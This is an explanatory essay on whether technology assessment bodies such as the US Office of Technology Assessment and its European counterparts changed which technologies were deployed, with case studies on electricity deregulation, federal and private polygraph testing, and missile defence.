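# Did technology assessment bodies change what was deployed?

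## What is a technology assessment body, and what could it decide?

Technology assessment (TA) is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform public decisions about it. The best-known TA bodies are offices that work for a legislature. The United States Congress created the first, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 and closed it in 1995 by ending its funding. France, Denmark, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the European Parliament set up their own from 1983 onwards. These offices have studied subjects ranging from generic drugs and missile defence to online gambling and large power cuts.

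A technology assessment body can be judged on whether its forecasts were accurate and on whether anyone built, bought, allowed or restricted anything differently because of it. These are separate questions because a forecast can change nothing or swing a vote regardless of its accuracy. Both questions now apply to the organisations that test AI models before release, and the older bodies have a record of about fifty years to check.

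### What worried Congress in 1972

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the task of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Technology assessment has no single authoritative definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, and the Act's phrase has served as the working definition in America. In Resources' *The Genie in the Bottle*, a commentator on the new law compared assessment to the controls of a car and expected it to work as a throttle as well as a brake.

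One of the two worries behind the Act was about the environment and a series of bitter disputes over large technical projects, notably a supersonic airliner and an anti-ballistic missile system. Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who led the campaign for OTA in the House, thought technology contributed to almost every major social problem and would also be part of almost every solution.

The other worry was that the federal agencies proposing the big programmes also supplied the experts who testified for them. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees were taking advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". Charles Mosher, a Republican supporter of the bill, told the House in 1972 that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive branch.

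Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that this second worry did more to get the bill passed, and one amendment supports that argument. The original bill provided for an eleven-member governing board, and Jack Brooks of Texas calculated that the president would in effect control seven of the seats. The House replaced that board with one made up entirely of members of Congress, then passed the bill 256 to 118.

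Opponents feared that the office would act as a regulator. Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, testified that human societies were too complex for any committee to trace a technology's effects, even past ones, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Others spoke of "technology arrestment". The bill's supporters responded by promising an office with less and less power. Daddario denied any plan to "regulate every gadget that comes down". John Davis, who managed the bill in the 1972 debate, agreed with a sceptical colleague that OTA would have no policymaking powers whatsoever over Congress. Marvin Esch, a Republican supporter, said its functions were "not functions of control, or even recommendation". OTA's lack of power over technology was therefore deliberate, one of the concessions its supporters made to get the office created.

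### How OTA worked

Committee chairs in the U.S. Congress could order a study from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), either on their own behalf or for the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's governing board, the Technology Assessment Board, could also start a study, as could OTA's director after consulting the board, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. The board had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, and its chair alternated between the two houses. The director also sat on the board but had no vote.

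The Act also provided for an advisory council of ten public members and the heads of two other congressional agencies, but it never had much influence. The first study concerned generic drugs, on which manufacturers and government experts had given Senator Edward Kennedy's subcommittee contradictory testimony. Kennedy also chaired the board, and Kunkle recounts that it approved the study without waiting a month for the council to meet. The council's chairman resigned in 1975.

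The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) got outside advice through its individual studies instead. For each major study, it assembled an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times. Staff and contractors gathered the material, outside reviewers read the drafts, and the board authorised release. A full assessment usually took one to two years, according to OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*.

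The original plan was for contractors to do nearly all the work under a small coordinating staff. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, told Statecraft in *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the contractors' reports were too technical for congressional staff to absorb, so OTA's staff took over the writing. They also condensed each report to a one-page "Senator-sized summary". By Blair's account, committee staff read the full reports closely, but members mostly did not.

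OTA was small. The Congressional Research Service puts OTA's budget at $2 million in the 1974 fiscal year and $21.3 million at its peak in 1995. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 from the 1985 fiscal year, and temporary recruits brought the total above 200, according to OTA. It issued about 750 publications, or some 34 a year, so a rough estimate at the peak budget is $600,000 per publication. Full assessments probably cost a good deal more, since that average includes short background papers. OTA's disc collection, *The OTA Legacy, 1972-1995*, holds more than 100,000 pages.

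With one early exception, those pages contain no advice on what to do. Blair told Statecraft that OTA made recommendations in its first assessment, realized this was probably a mistake, and never did so again. Later reports set out several options and the likely consequences of each. Blair concedes that readers could sometimes infer a preference from how the consequences were presented, but he denies that anyone intended it. Avoiding recommendations protected OTA from the charge of making policy, but it also makes OTA's influence harder to trace, because there is usually no recommendation to compare with what Congress then did.

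The U.S. Congress barred OTA from operating "any laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities", so its analysts could not test a drug or a missile interceptor themselves. Unlike bodies that run tests, OTA relied on other people's data and the judgement of experts.

The Act gave OTA two ways to get that data. Federal agencies, but not private companies, had to hand over information on request. The board could also, by majority vote, issue anyone a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or appear as a witness. It never used this power. Blair's explanation is that by the 1980s many board members also chaired the standing committees that dealt with science and technology. If an agency withheld its figures for the cost and performance of an energy technology, a board member could press the agency for them or threaten a subpoena from the member's own committee. OTA usually got what it wanted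 from agencies by relying on its board members' authority as committee chairs.

### The European bodies

European parliaments admired OTA and copied it loosely. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) describes three broad models from earlier research. In the first, a parliamentary committee leads the work. In the second, parliament has an office for the work, which an outside research institute may run. In the third, an independent institute works at a distance from parliament and also tries to stimulate public debate. The table shows seven bodies as they were in 2012.

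| Body | Founded | Who controls it | Whom it serves | May it advise a course of action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: parliamentary office (OPECST) | 1983 | Members of parliament, who lead the studies themselves | Parliament | Yes |
| Denmark: Danish Board of Technology | 1986 | Its own board; a private foundation since 2012 | Parliament and public | Yes, but it need not |
| Netherlands: Rathenau Institute | 1986 | A board that the science minister appoints | Parliament and public | Yes, at times bluntly |
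| European Parliament: STOA | 1987 | A panel of its members; contractors do the research | Parliament | Mostly sets out options |
| Britain: parliamentary office (POST) | 1989 | A board of parliamentarians and outside experts | Parliament | No, neutral briefings |
| Germany: parliamentary office (TAB) | 1989 | A committee of members; a research institute runs it under contract | Parliament | No, options only |
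| Switzerland: TA-SWISS | 1991, as a pilot | A steering committee, mostly scientists | Parliament, government and public | Yes |

The French and the Germans disagreed about where analysis stops and politics starts. In France, members of parliament lead the studies and write the reports. The French office's founders considered having scientists do the analysis and leaving the conclusions to members, but decided this would not work because drawing policy conclusions is itself political and takes detailed knowledge of the subject. In Germany, scientists write the reports and take no side. A committee of members from every party then decides whether to accept each report, and the Bundestag publishes it as an official paper, which members must discuss but need not act on.

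A second disagreement is over who should do the assessing. In expert TA, specialists study the technology and report, perhaps after consulting industry and pressure groups. In participatory TA, lay citizens or affected groups deliberate and report their own conclusions. The Danish Board of Technology made participatory TA famous with its consensus conference, in which a small lay panel questions experts and writes an agreed report. The Swiss body has a formal duty to involve the public.

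OTA belongs on the expert side, though some of its former staff would object. The Congressional Research Service quotes one who called the charge that it left citizens out "outrageous", since its process was "nothing if not participatory". Much of the disagreement is over what counts as participation. The public took part in OTA's work mainly through organised interest groups, while its critics meant ordinary people with no stake to defend. Richard Sclove, one of those critics, argued that somebody's values shape every study, starting with the choice of what to study, and that OTA's air of objectivity hid this. That is a good reason to let citizens help frame the questions, but a weaker one for letting them settle technical questions, such as whether a missile shield would work. Technical questions were a large part of what Congress had wanted help with.

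None of these bodies, American or European, could approve or block a technology. Ganzevles and van Est sort the European bodies' formal tasks into six kinds, including analysing impacts, watching trends, informing policy and involving society. None of the six is a power to license, veto or delay. The bodies also generally did not check whether a device did what its maker claimed. For example, the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a guide from EPTA, the European network of such bodies, states that assessing whether technologies function is not the Danish board's task.

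### Deployment decisions, and when to make them

Technology assessment bodies never had the power to make deployment decisions themselves. A deployment decision is a decision to build, buy, fund, license, release, restrict or withdraw a technology. In 1974 the French government decided to build a large series of nuclear power stations. Britain decided in 1982 to buy American Trident II missiles for its submarines. Congress refused further funding for the supersonic airliner in 1971. American regulators licensed insulin made by genetically modified bacteria in 1982, and OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in 2022. The United States restricted the use of ozone-destroying gases in spray cans in 1978, and the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004.

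Parliamentary hearings, newspaper debates and calls for more research may lead to a deployment decision, but they are not deployment decisions themselves. The people who make these decisions also differ widely among the examples. The U.S. Congress expected to use OTA's work where government might consider "support for, or management or regulation of" a technology. That excludes the many cases in which a company decides for itself what to sell and when to withdraw it. In those cases, a report to legislators can affect deployment only indirectly, through a law or the threat of one.

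Technology assessment also faces a problem of timing, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, factories, habits and whole industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. An early British Royal Commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could have done a great deal about smog and suburban sprawl at low cost if they had foreseen them, but by the time their successors could see these problems, cities were full of cars.

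Technology assessment is an attempt to ease the first half of this dilemma by providing knowledge while change is still easy. Mosher made that case for OTA in 1972, contrasting it with Congress's auditors, who arrived "after the water is over the dam". Collingridge doubted that forecasting could ever provide enough knowledge, and advised choosing technologies that people could still correct later.

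The dilemma also arises when assessment bodies choose topics. A body that starts on a subject early, as some European offices did with synthetic biology, may find that no politician yet has a decision to make about it. If it waits until the subject is on the agenda, as with energy or climate change, it will have an audience, but according to Ganzevles and van Est it will also compete with many other advisers.

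OTA's overseers tended to prefer that it wait for requests from committees. In the late 1970s its second director, Russell Peterson, drew up a list of priorities to help the office look further ahead. The committee chairs on the board saw this as a threat to the studies they wanted done now, and Peterson left after barely a year. The next director, John Gibbons, introduced an annual survey of what the committees needed.

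## How can anyone tell whether an assessment changed a decision?

OTA's reports were not binding and listed several options, so a later law could easily match one of those options even if nobody had read the report. To find out whether a study changed a decision, a historian has to separate its effect from everything else that favored the same decision, usually years later and from incomplete records.

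### Why influence is hard to see

Politicians hear from many people. By the early 2000s about 10,000 people worked directly in lobbying in Brussels, according to a 2004 book from the Europäische Akademie, a German institute that studies the consequences of science. At a 2006 hearing, Bart Gordon, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that much of what members received came from "advocates selling their point of view", the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. A legislator can get the same argument from a lobbyist, a regulator, a newspaper and an assessment within a month. If the legislator then votes that way, nobody, perhaps including the legislator, can easily say which source made the difference.

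Much of the evidence of influence also comes from the assessors, who have budgets to defend. *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993) is a fairly frank self-assessment by the Office of Technology Assessment. Five staff members reviewed 18 reports, two chosen by the managers of each of OTA's nine programmes. Eight reports had no index, and in a few the reviewers could hardly locate the findings. Most of the congressional staff they interviewed had time only for the summary, and some complained about the wait for a full report when legislation was close. The reviewers were judging the quality of the analysis and did not set out to trace reports to votes. They write in the introduction that OTA "helped frame congressional debate" in many instances, but they name no decision there that went differently as a result.

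People also use reports to support choices they have already made. Weiss (1989), in *Congressional committees as users of analysis*, interviewed committee staff and found that they knew of plenty of analysis but used it mainly for political advantage. Whiteman (1985), in *The Fate of Policy Analysis in Congressional Decision Making*, sorted committees' use of analysis into three types. In substantive use, the committee has no settled position and the analysis helps it form one. In elaborative use, it has a position and uses the analysis to fill in the details. In strategic use, it has already decided and uses the analysis to defend its position. Strategic use changes the argument more than the decision, yet it probably leaves the clearest record, since a member defending a position has every reason to quote a helpful report aloud.

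### Instrumental and conceptual use

Researchers who study policy advice usually distinguish between instrumental use, in which an assessment is a direct reason for a particular decision, and conceptual use, in which it helps people understand a problem but leads to no particular decision. A committee uses an assessment instrumentally when it writes a safety limit into a bill because the assessment found the limit workable. The use is conceptual if a member reads the same assessment and starts to think of power lines as a health question, without considering any bill.

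Researchers disagree somewhat about whether conceptual or instrumental use is more common. The Europäische Akademie's book came out of TAMI, a joint project of European assessors on the methods and impact of their work. Drawing on the few existing studies of how policymakers use assessments, the TAMI group concluded that assessors can expect conceptual use but not instrumental use. Weiss found nearly the opposite among congressional committee staff, who took analysis seriously as a warning of trouble and as guidance on particular issues but showed little sign of using it to rethink a problem. One explanation in *Congressional committees as users of analysis* is that the rethinking happens elsewhere and filters into Congress through informal channels.

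The use of interviews may explain part of the difference. Staff are likely to remember which report supplied the figure for an amendment, but much less likely to remember where they picked up the assumption behind it, so interviews probably undercount conceptual use. However, conceptual use affects deployment only if it eventually influences a decision, and the longer that takes, the weaker the case for crediting any one report.

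### The TAMI table

TAMI's twelve partners, including the Danish, Dutch, British and Swiss bodies, tried to list everything that technology assessment can achieve. They defined impact as any change in what the relevant people know, think or do about a technological issue. They then made a grid of three levels of impact by three kinds of issue and filled its nine boxes with 21 roles drawn from their own experience and existing case studies.

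| Kind of issue | Raising knowledge | Forming opinions | Initialising actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological and scientific | (a) technical options made visible; (b) overview of consequences | (f) political agenda set; (g) public debate stimulated; (h) visions or scenarios introduced | (o) new initiative to study the problem further; (p) new orientation in policy |
| Societal | (c) structure of conflicts made clear | (i) self-reflection among the parties; (j) deadlock broken; (k) trust built | (q) new ways of governing introduced; (r) initiative to widen public debate |
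| Policy | (d) policy objectives explored; (e) existing policies assessed | (l) policies made more comprehensive; (m) policies evaluated through debate; (n) process seen as democratic | (s) policy alternatives filtered; (t) innovations implemented; (u) new legislation passed |

Most of this table does not directly concern deployment. Roles (a) to (e) roughly describe what any competent study contains, and roles (f) to (n) concern the debate. Even among the actions, a new research programme or citizens' panel does not itself change what is deployed. Nearly all the deployment effects are in the bottom right-hand box. New legislation (u) counts if it permits, funds or restricts a technology, but not if it only sets up a committee. An implemented innovation (t) counts if public money or permission brought it into use. Filtering alternatives (s) counts only if an option gains or loses money or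 permission as a result. Outside that box, further study (o), which politicians sometimes order to postpone a choice, counts only if use of the technology is formally banned in the meantime, because the ban is a restriction for as long as it lasts.

The TAMI group thought that technology assessment's "method toolbox" did not extend to the bottom right-hand box, which covers decisions. Assessors have methods for producing knowledge and organising debate, but none for taking decisions, and legislators would resent an adviser who tried. What happens to their advice then depends on interests and bargains that assessors do not control. The group therefore preferred to treat decisions as outside effects that depend on the state of politics. It conceded that evidence of direct impact was scarce, and attributed this to the difficulty of tracing advice after politicians have reworked it.

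This is partly right, since a study can be careful even if politicians ignore it, and an office whose survival depended on its influence would soon become a lobby. But the argument about methods only limits what assessors may try to do, and taxpayers may still ask about the results. A weather office can't order ships to stay in port, but it is fair to ask whether captains heeded its warnings. The TAMI group accepted that public funding raises the question of whether technology assessment is worth the money. Its definition of impact can't settle that question, because it counts a study as having an impact if one relevant person learned something from it, and almost any office would pass that test.

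A body that a legislature funds to inform decisions should therefore be judged partly by those decisions. This standard is fairer for a whole record than for a single report. One good report may have no effect because an election came at the wrong time, but an office that produced several hundred reports, as OTA did, cannot blame every failure on bad timing.

### Four checks and three verdicts

Four questions help to separate strong claims of influence from weak ones.

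1. Timing: did the report precede the decision? The publication date is the usual evidence, but a documented briefing or draft can carry the findings earlier.
2. Addressee: did it reach someone with the power to decide? For a law, that means a legislative committee or a minister. For a product that needs no licence, it usually means the company.
3. Trace: does a law, budget, committee report or minister cite it? A newspaper story is not enough, and neither is the assessor's own annual report.
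4. Counterfactual: was the decision likely anyway? The best evidence is what was already under way, such as earlier bills, moves by regulators and falling prices, along with what comparable places decided without an assessment.

The trace and the counterfactual each make up for a weakness in the other. A citation shows that the decision-maker knew of the report, but a politician who had already decided could have cited it too. The counterfactual helps avoid mistaking such a citation for influence, but it is the most uncertain of the four because it concerns something that never happened.

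These checks will miss some real influence, especially conceptual use. OTA's staff briefed congressional aides and testified at hearings as well as publishing, and conversations often leave no written record. Erring towards scepticism still seems better, because so many of the claims of influence come from people who worked for the office concerned.

A claim is well supported if it passes all four checks. To pass the counterfactual check, there must be good reason to think that the decision would otherwise have been different or made much later. A claim is plausible if it passes the timing and addressee checks and either the trace or the counterfactual check. Any weaker claim is rated "not shown", though the assessment may still have mattered a good deal.

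### A worked example: competition in electric power

Peter Blair, who ran OTA's energy programme, told Statecraft that a study of electric power was an example of foresight that proved useful to Congress. In the 1980s most Americans bought electricity from a regulated monopoly that generated, transmitted and delivered it. Blair recalls that the question for OTA was whether the system would "fall apart" under deregulation. OTA concluded that it would not if Congress deregulated carefully, "and that is indeed what happened", Blair says. Blair remembers that John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was particularly appreciative because the utilities were "screaming" at him that the industry would collapse.

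Dingell's committee had asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) how more "wheeling" would affect reliability. Wheeling means using one utility's transmission lines to carry power between other buyers and sellers. OTA's *Electric Power Wheeling and Dealing* (1989) found that fears of a basic conflict between competition and the power system "do not appear to be well founded", and that the remaining problems would be "much less technical than political and institutional". OTA called the benefits of competition speculative, could not say whether they would outweigh the added costs, and did not endorse more competition. It named three laws that Congress could amend if it wanted more competition, including the Federal Power Act and the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which restricted the ownership and structure of power companies.

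Congress amended both in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. It exempted a new class of wholesale generators from the 1935 Act and widened the power of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to make utilities carry other companies' electricity. NRRI (1993), a research institute for utility regulators, described the change as lifting legal barriers in generation markets. The change was a deployment decision because it let companies build and run plants on terms that the old law had denied them.

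The timing fits the claim, because OTA published its report in May 1989 and the president signed the Act in October 1992. But Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana had already introduced a bill to exempt wholesale generators on 9 February 1989, three months before the report. The *Report of the Committee on Legislation and Regulatory Reform* (1992) called the bill the first significant proposal to reform the 1935 Act. OTA had held workshops with utilities, regulators and independent producers since September 1987, so some of its thinking could have reached the Senate before the report came out, though that is a guess.

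The strongest evidence for the claim is that Dingell's committee both ordered the study and approved the House version of the bill. Dingell also submitted the final text to the House, according to the House conference report. The connection is closer on wheeling (carrying power for others), the part of the reform nearest to OTA's subject, because that change came from the House. Existing law let FERC order a utility to carry power only if the order preserved existing competitive relationships, and in 1984 the commission interpreted this as a ban on orders that would significantly increase competition. The House bill removed the restriction, while the Senate bill reformed the 1935 Act without a matching change on wheeling.

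The trace is much weaker. Blair was a manager of the study and was recalling Dingell's gratitude decades later. The *Report of the Committee on Legislation and Regulatory Reform*, in its pages on wholesale power and wheeling, cites the Department of Energy's analysis of how to amend the 1935 Act and an industry group's paper on competitive bidding, but not OTA. However, that report is a lawyers' review, not a legislative record. A citation is more likely in the committee reports on the bills, House Report 102-474 and Senate Report 102-72, and one there would satisfy the check.

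Without a citation, the only evidence of influence is resemblance between the study and the law, and the closest resemblances are in minor provisions. OTA complained that nobody was collecting useful figures on wheeling, and the House bill required FERC to make utilities file yearly information on their transmission capacity. OTA also noted unresolved concerns about the health effects of the electric and magnetic fields around power lines, and the Act included a research programme on them. Others shared both concerns. In any case, both provisions count as further study (o) in the TAMI table, and neither changed what anyone could build.

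The counterfactual is the hardest test for Blair's claim, because other forces were already pushing towards competition. The 1978 Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act required utilities to buy power from certain outside producers, which began the movement towards a market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Restructuring Background*. Those producers often matched the utilities on cost, which undermined the case for monopoly, as Hirsh (2013) points out in *Fifteen Years Later*. OTA counted six states that had formally adopted competitive bidding for new supplies by 1989 and another 17 that were introducing or considering it. In March 1988, FERC had proposed rules to encourage bidding and independent producers. It was still pursuing market pricing in 1991, according to the *Report of the Committee on Electric Utility Regulation* (1992).

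Electricity was also deregulated late. *Power Struggles* (1996), a Brookings paper on the reforms, says they came after more than a decade of similar moves in other regulated industries. New generating technology was undercutting the utilities' recent plants, which produced power at 4 to 7 cents a kilowatt-hour from coal and 9 to 15 cents from nuclear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Utility Restructuring*. The Gulf War and President Bush's National Energy Strategy of February 1991 then gave Congress a reason to pass a large energy bill.

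The bill's passage through the Senate suggests that competition in generation was not the main obstacle. Opponents of several provisions blocked the bill in November 1991. Its sponsors brought it back without four provisions, including those on car fuel economy and drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, but left the title on wholesale generators unchanged. The Senate then passed the bill by 94 votes to 4.

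Even without OTA, therefore, Congress would probably have opened wholesale generation to competition. It is less certain that Congress would have adopted wheeling. The utilities were warning of collapse, and a neutral finding that the system could cope may have made that warning easier to dismiss. Showing that the study changed the decision on wheeling would require evidence that Dingell or the committee had been ready to drop it until they saw the study, and Blair does not claim this.

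Blair's claim meets the tests for timing and addressee but not those for trace or counterfactual, so the verdict is "not shown". A citation of the assessment in either committee report would raise the verdict to "plausible".

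## Did the US Office of Technology Assessment stop or restrict any technology?

The electricity law of 1992 let companies do something that older laws had forbidden, whereas OTA's critics in the 1980s feared that the office would obstruct new technology. Their best evidence came from two disputes between OTA and the Reagan administration, over lie detectors and missile defence. In each, OTA published findings that weakened the case for a presidential plan, and the plan later shrank.

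### Lie detectors in the federal government

A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and skin response during questioning. No bodily response is unique to lying, so an examiner must infer deception by comparing reactions to different questions. Federal agencies had used polygraphs for decades before the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied them, and the decision at stake was how widely to use them. Agencies gave about 7,000 tests in 1973 and about 23,000 in 1982, according to OTA's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gave almost half of the 1982 tests. More than 90 per cent of those given outside the NSA and the CIA were for criminal investigations.

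On 11 March 1983 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 84 (NSDD-84), which was meant to stop officials from leaking secrets to the press. It allowed agencies to order employees to take a polygraph test during a leak investigation and to punish those who refused. It also required people with access to the most sensitive intelligence to submit anything they wrote about intelligence for official review, for life.

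The Defense Department wanted to go further and use the polygraph for screening, which means testing people who aren't suspected of anything in particular. Under its draft rules, it would have tested staff and contractors before giving them access to certain secrets, and at irregular intervals afterwards. In October 1983 the Justice Department announced a policy that let other agencies do the same. More than 2.5 million federal workers could have faced a test in a leak investigation, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983).

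Jack Brooks, the committee's chairman, had objected in 1972 to the president's influence over OTA's planned board. On 3 February 1983 he and the committee's senior Republican, Frank Horton, asked OTA to review the scientific evidence on whether polygraph tests work. They did not ask about privacy, the constitution or whether the tests were useful in other ways. Their request came five weeks before the directive, but a Defense Department panel had recommended changes to the department's security programme in 1982.

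### What OTA found about screening

OTA found that the validity of a polygraph test depended on its purpose. In a typical criminal investigation, detectives have already narrowed the suspects to a few and know details of the crime, so the examiner can ask specific questions. For this kind of test, OTA found ten studies of real cases and 14 laboratory simulations that met minimum scientific standards.

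*Conclusions*, the last chapter of OTA's memorandum, reports that in studies of real cases, polygraph tests correctly identified an average of 86 per cent of guilty people and 76 per cent of innocent people. Results varied widely, with one study correctly clearing 94 per cent of the innocent and another only 12.5 per cent. The averages in laboratory studies were lower, at 64 per cent for the guilty and 58 per cent for the innocent. OTA counted inconclusive tests as failures, which lowered all these figures. It concluded that the polygraph detected deception better than chance in criminal investigations, but with error rates "that could be considered significant".

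OTA found only four relevant studies of polygraph screening, and none had measured accuracy for the purposes the administration proposed. One tested students on questions unrelated to national security. Another was a survey by an intelligence committee, which rated the polygraph the most productive way to investigate people's backgrounds. OTA pointed out that this rating concerned usefulness rather than accuracy, since a frightened applicant may confess whether or not the machine can detect a lie. The CIA told OTA that classified research supported the agency's own tests, but OTA did not review that research.

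OTA also raised an objection that did not depend on the quality of the research. When very few of the people tested are guilty, even an accurate test flags more innocent people than guilty ones, because so many more innocent people take it. The table shows OTA's hypothetical examples for 1,000 people, assuming the test is equally accurate for the guilty and the innocent.

| Accuracy assumed | Guilty people among 1,000 | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are guilty |
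|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | about 47 | about 47 | 50% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 95 | about a third |
| 95% | 1 | 1 | about 50 | about 2% |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | about 10 | about 9% |

These accuracy figures were higher than those in the criminal studies. The NSA replied that it saw very few false alarms in practice, that it never relied on the test alone, and that people's admissions before or after the test mattered most. That is a reasonable defence of the polygraph as an aid to interrogation, but in making it the NSA gave up the claim that the machine can tell who is lying.

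### Did OTA stop the federal plans?

OTA's director, John Gibbons, presented the findings at a hearing on 19 October 1983. A month later the House Committee on Government Operations recommended that the Defense Department drop its draft rules and that the president rescind the directive's sections on polygraphs and lifelong review. If they refused, the committee wanted Congress to pass a law. The committee found "no scientific evidence" for the validity of screening, a stronger claim than OTA's finding that the available research did not establish it.

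In early 1984 the administration suspended both sections of the directive. The Defense Department had proposed open-ended screening, but in the mid-1980s Congress instead let it run a programme limited to a few thousand tests a year. In late 1985 Reagan signed another directive that called for wider testing of people with access to secrets. The secretary of state, George Shultz, made it known that he would rather resign than work under such a system, and the White House retreated. As a result, federal screening grew more slowly and narrowly, but it never stopped.

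By 26 July 1983 Brooks had obtained an amendment that prevented the Defense Department from applying its new rules before 15 April 1984. OTA had not yet reported, so it cannot have caused that delay. It could have influenced the administration's later suspension of the directive, because by then its report had gone to a committee that could credibly threaten legislation. OTA's influence on the committee is also very well documented. The committee's report has a whole section on OTA's study, repeats the arithmetic about innocent people, and bases its findings on screening largely on OTA's work.

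The evidence that the outcome would have been different without OTA is much weaker. Brooks's committee hardly needed persuading, since it had concluded in 1965 that the evidence did not support the polygraph and had recommended banning all government use of it in 1976. A federal employees' union also opposed the tests. Editors, publishers and former officials attacked the lifelong review of writings, which OTA never studied. That policy was in the same directive as the polygraph tests, so some of the pressure that defeated the polygraph section was about censorship.

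OTA may have changed the committee's argument more than its members' votes. In 1976 the committee had opposed every federal use of the polygraph, but in 1983 it accepted OTA's distinction between screening and criminal investigation and concentrated on screening. However, the 1983 inquiry was about the new plans, so the change may reflect its narrower subject. Six Republicans on the committee dissented despite having OTA's findings. The claim that OTA helped to restrict federal polygraph testing is rated "plausible" because it passes the checks on timing, addressee and trace but not the counterfactual check.

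### The ban on testing by private employers

A much larger restriction came five years later. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking workers or job applicants to take a lie detector test. Private companies had been giving far more tests than the government, perhaps two million a year by estimates the bill's supporters used. The act clearly changed deployment, because it ended a common business practice.

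The Act has wide exemptions. It does not cover federal, state or local governments as employers, and federal agencies may test certain contractors in defence and intelligence work. Companies that provide security guards or armoured cars, or that handle controlled drugs, may test some applicants. Any employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may ask an employee to take a test if it reasonably suspects that the employee was involved, but it needs other evidence before dismissing anyone.

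The general rule closely matches OTA's findings, since it bans routine screening but permits tests in the investigation of a particular incident, but the exemptions do not match them. OTA had specifically examined government screening and found no adequate evidence for it, yet Congress let the government continue. There is also no scientific reason to think that a polygraph works better on people applying to be guards than on people applying to be cashiers. Congress seems to have used the science where it suited a bargain among unions, employers and the security agencies.

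The memorandum came early enough to have influenced the bill. It also reached people with power over the bill, including two of the bill's leading Senate supporters, Edward Kennedy and Orrin Hatch, who had both served on OTA's governing board. Supporters put the memorandum's findings on screening into the legislative record, which is evidence that they used it.

But a movement towards a ban already existed. Massachusetts had outlawed employers' lie detector tests in 1959, and many other states had since restricted them. Unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned for a federal law for years, and the House had passed an earlier version in 1986. The state laws matter most here because they show that legislatures were willing to restrict these tests without an OTA study. OTA probably made the federal ban easier to defend, especially to members who distrusted the unions, but it is hard to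 argue that there would have been no ban without OTA. This claim is also "plausible".

### Three reports on missile defence

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was at a much earlier stage than the polygraph. In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was supposed to let a later president and Congress decide in the early 1990s whether to build a defence against Soviet missiles. Critics called it "Star Wars" because many of the proposed weapons would fire lasers or particle beams from space.

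OTA commissioned its first study from Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later became secretary of defense. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), Carter judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense "so remote that it should not serve as the basis" of policy. Nobody had yet built a suitable beam weapon, even in a laboratory, but Carter thought it would be harder to combine such weapons into a system that would survive an attack and cost less than the Soviet measures to defeat it.

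Part of the argument was that saving some missile silos takes fewer interceptors than saving every city. Suppose ten warheads are heading for ten silos and the defender is content to save one. The defender can wait to see where the warheads are going, pick a silo with one warhead approaching, and use a single interceptor. If the defender wants to save all of ten cities, the attacker can send all ten warheads to any one of them, so with short-range interceptors each city needs ten of its own, or 100 altogether. If the attacker doubles the number of warheads, the silo defender needs one more interceptor and the city defender needs another 100.

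Carter also described cheap ways of defeating the defence. A laser in orbit would have to hit a missile while its engines were burning, and the engines of America's newest large missile burned for about three minutes. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile of about the same size could finish burning in under one minute if it carried a quarter less payload. The Soviet Union could also attack the satellites or deliver bombs by aircraft and cruise missile. Carter thought people could reasonably disagree about the value of a partial defence, such as one that protected missile silos.

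The second study, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), reached much the same conclusion more cautiously. OTA found that guaranteeing the survival of the American population "appears impossible to achieve" if the Soviets were determined to prevent it, and added that the administration seemed to agree. It thought engineers could build a defence that made an attack on silos much more costly. OTA took no side on whether to press ahead with SDI or scale it back.

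Congress ordered the third study by law and specifically asked whether anyone could write the necessary software. By then the Pentagon's SDI office had a design for a first phase, in which hundreds of satellites would launch small rockets to collide with rising missiles, and rockets on the ground would intercept warheads that got through. In *SDI* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, this system might be ready between 1995 and 2000 and might then destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads.

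The warning about software attracted the most attention. Large systems such as the telephone network had become dependable only after years of use, during which engineers found and corrected faults. A missile defence could not go through that process, because its first full trial would be a nuclear war. OTA saw a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. It defined "significant" as large enough to take seriously, and "catastrophic" as a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance. The SDI office answered that the problems were manageable and that the military had deployed other complex systems, including the Minuteman missile, without testing them completely.

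### The Pentagon and the Heritage Foundation object

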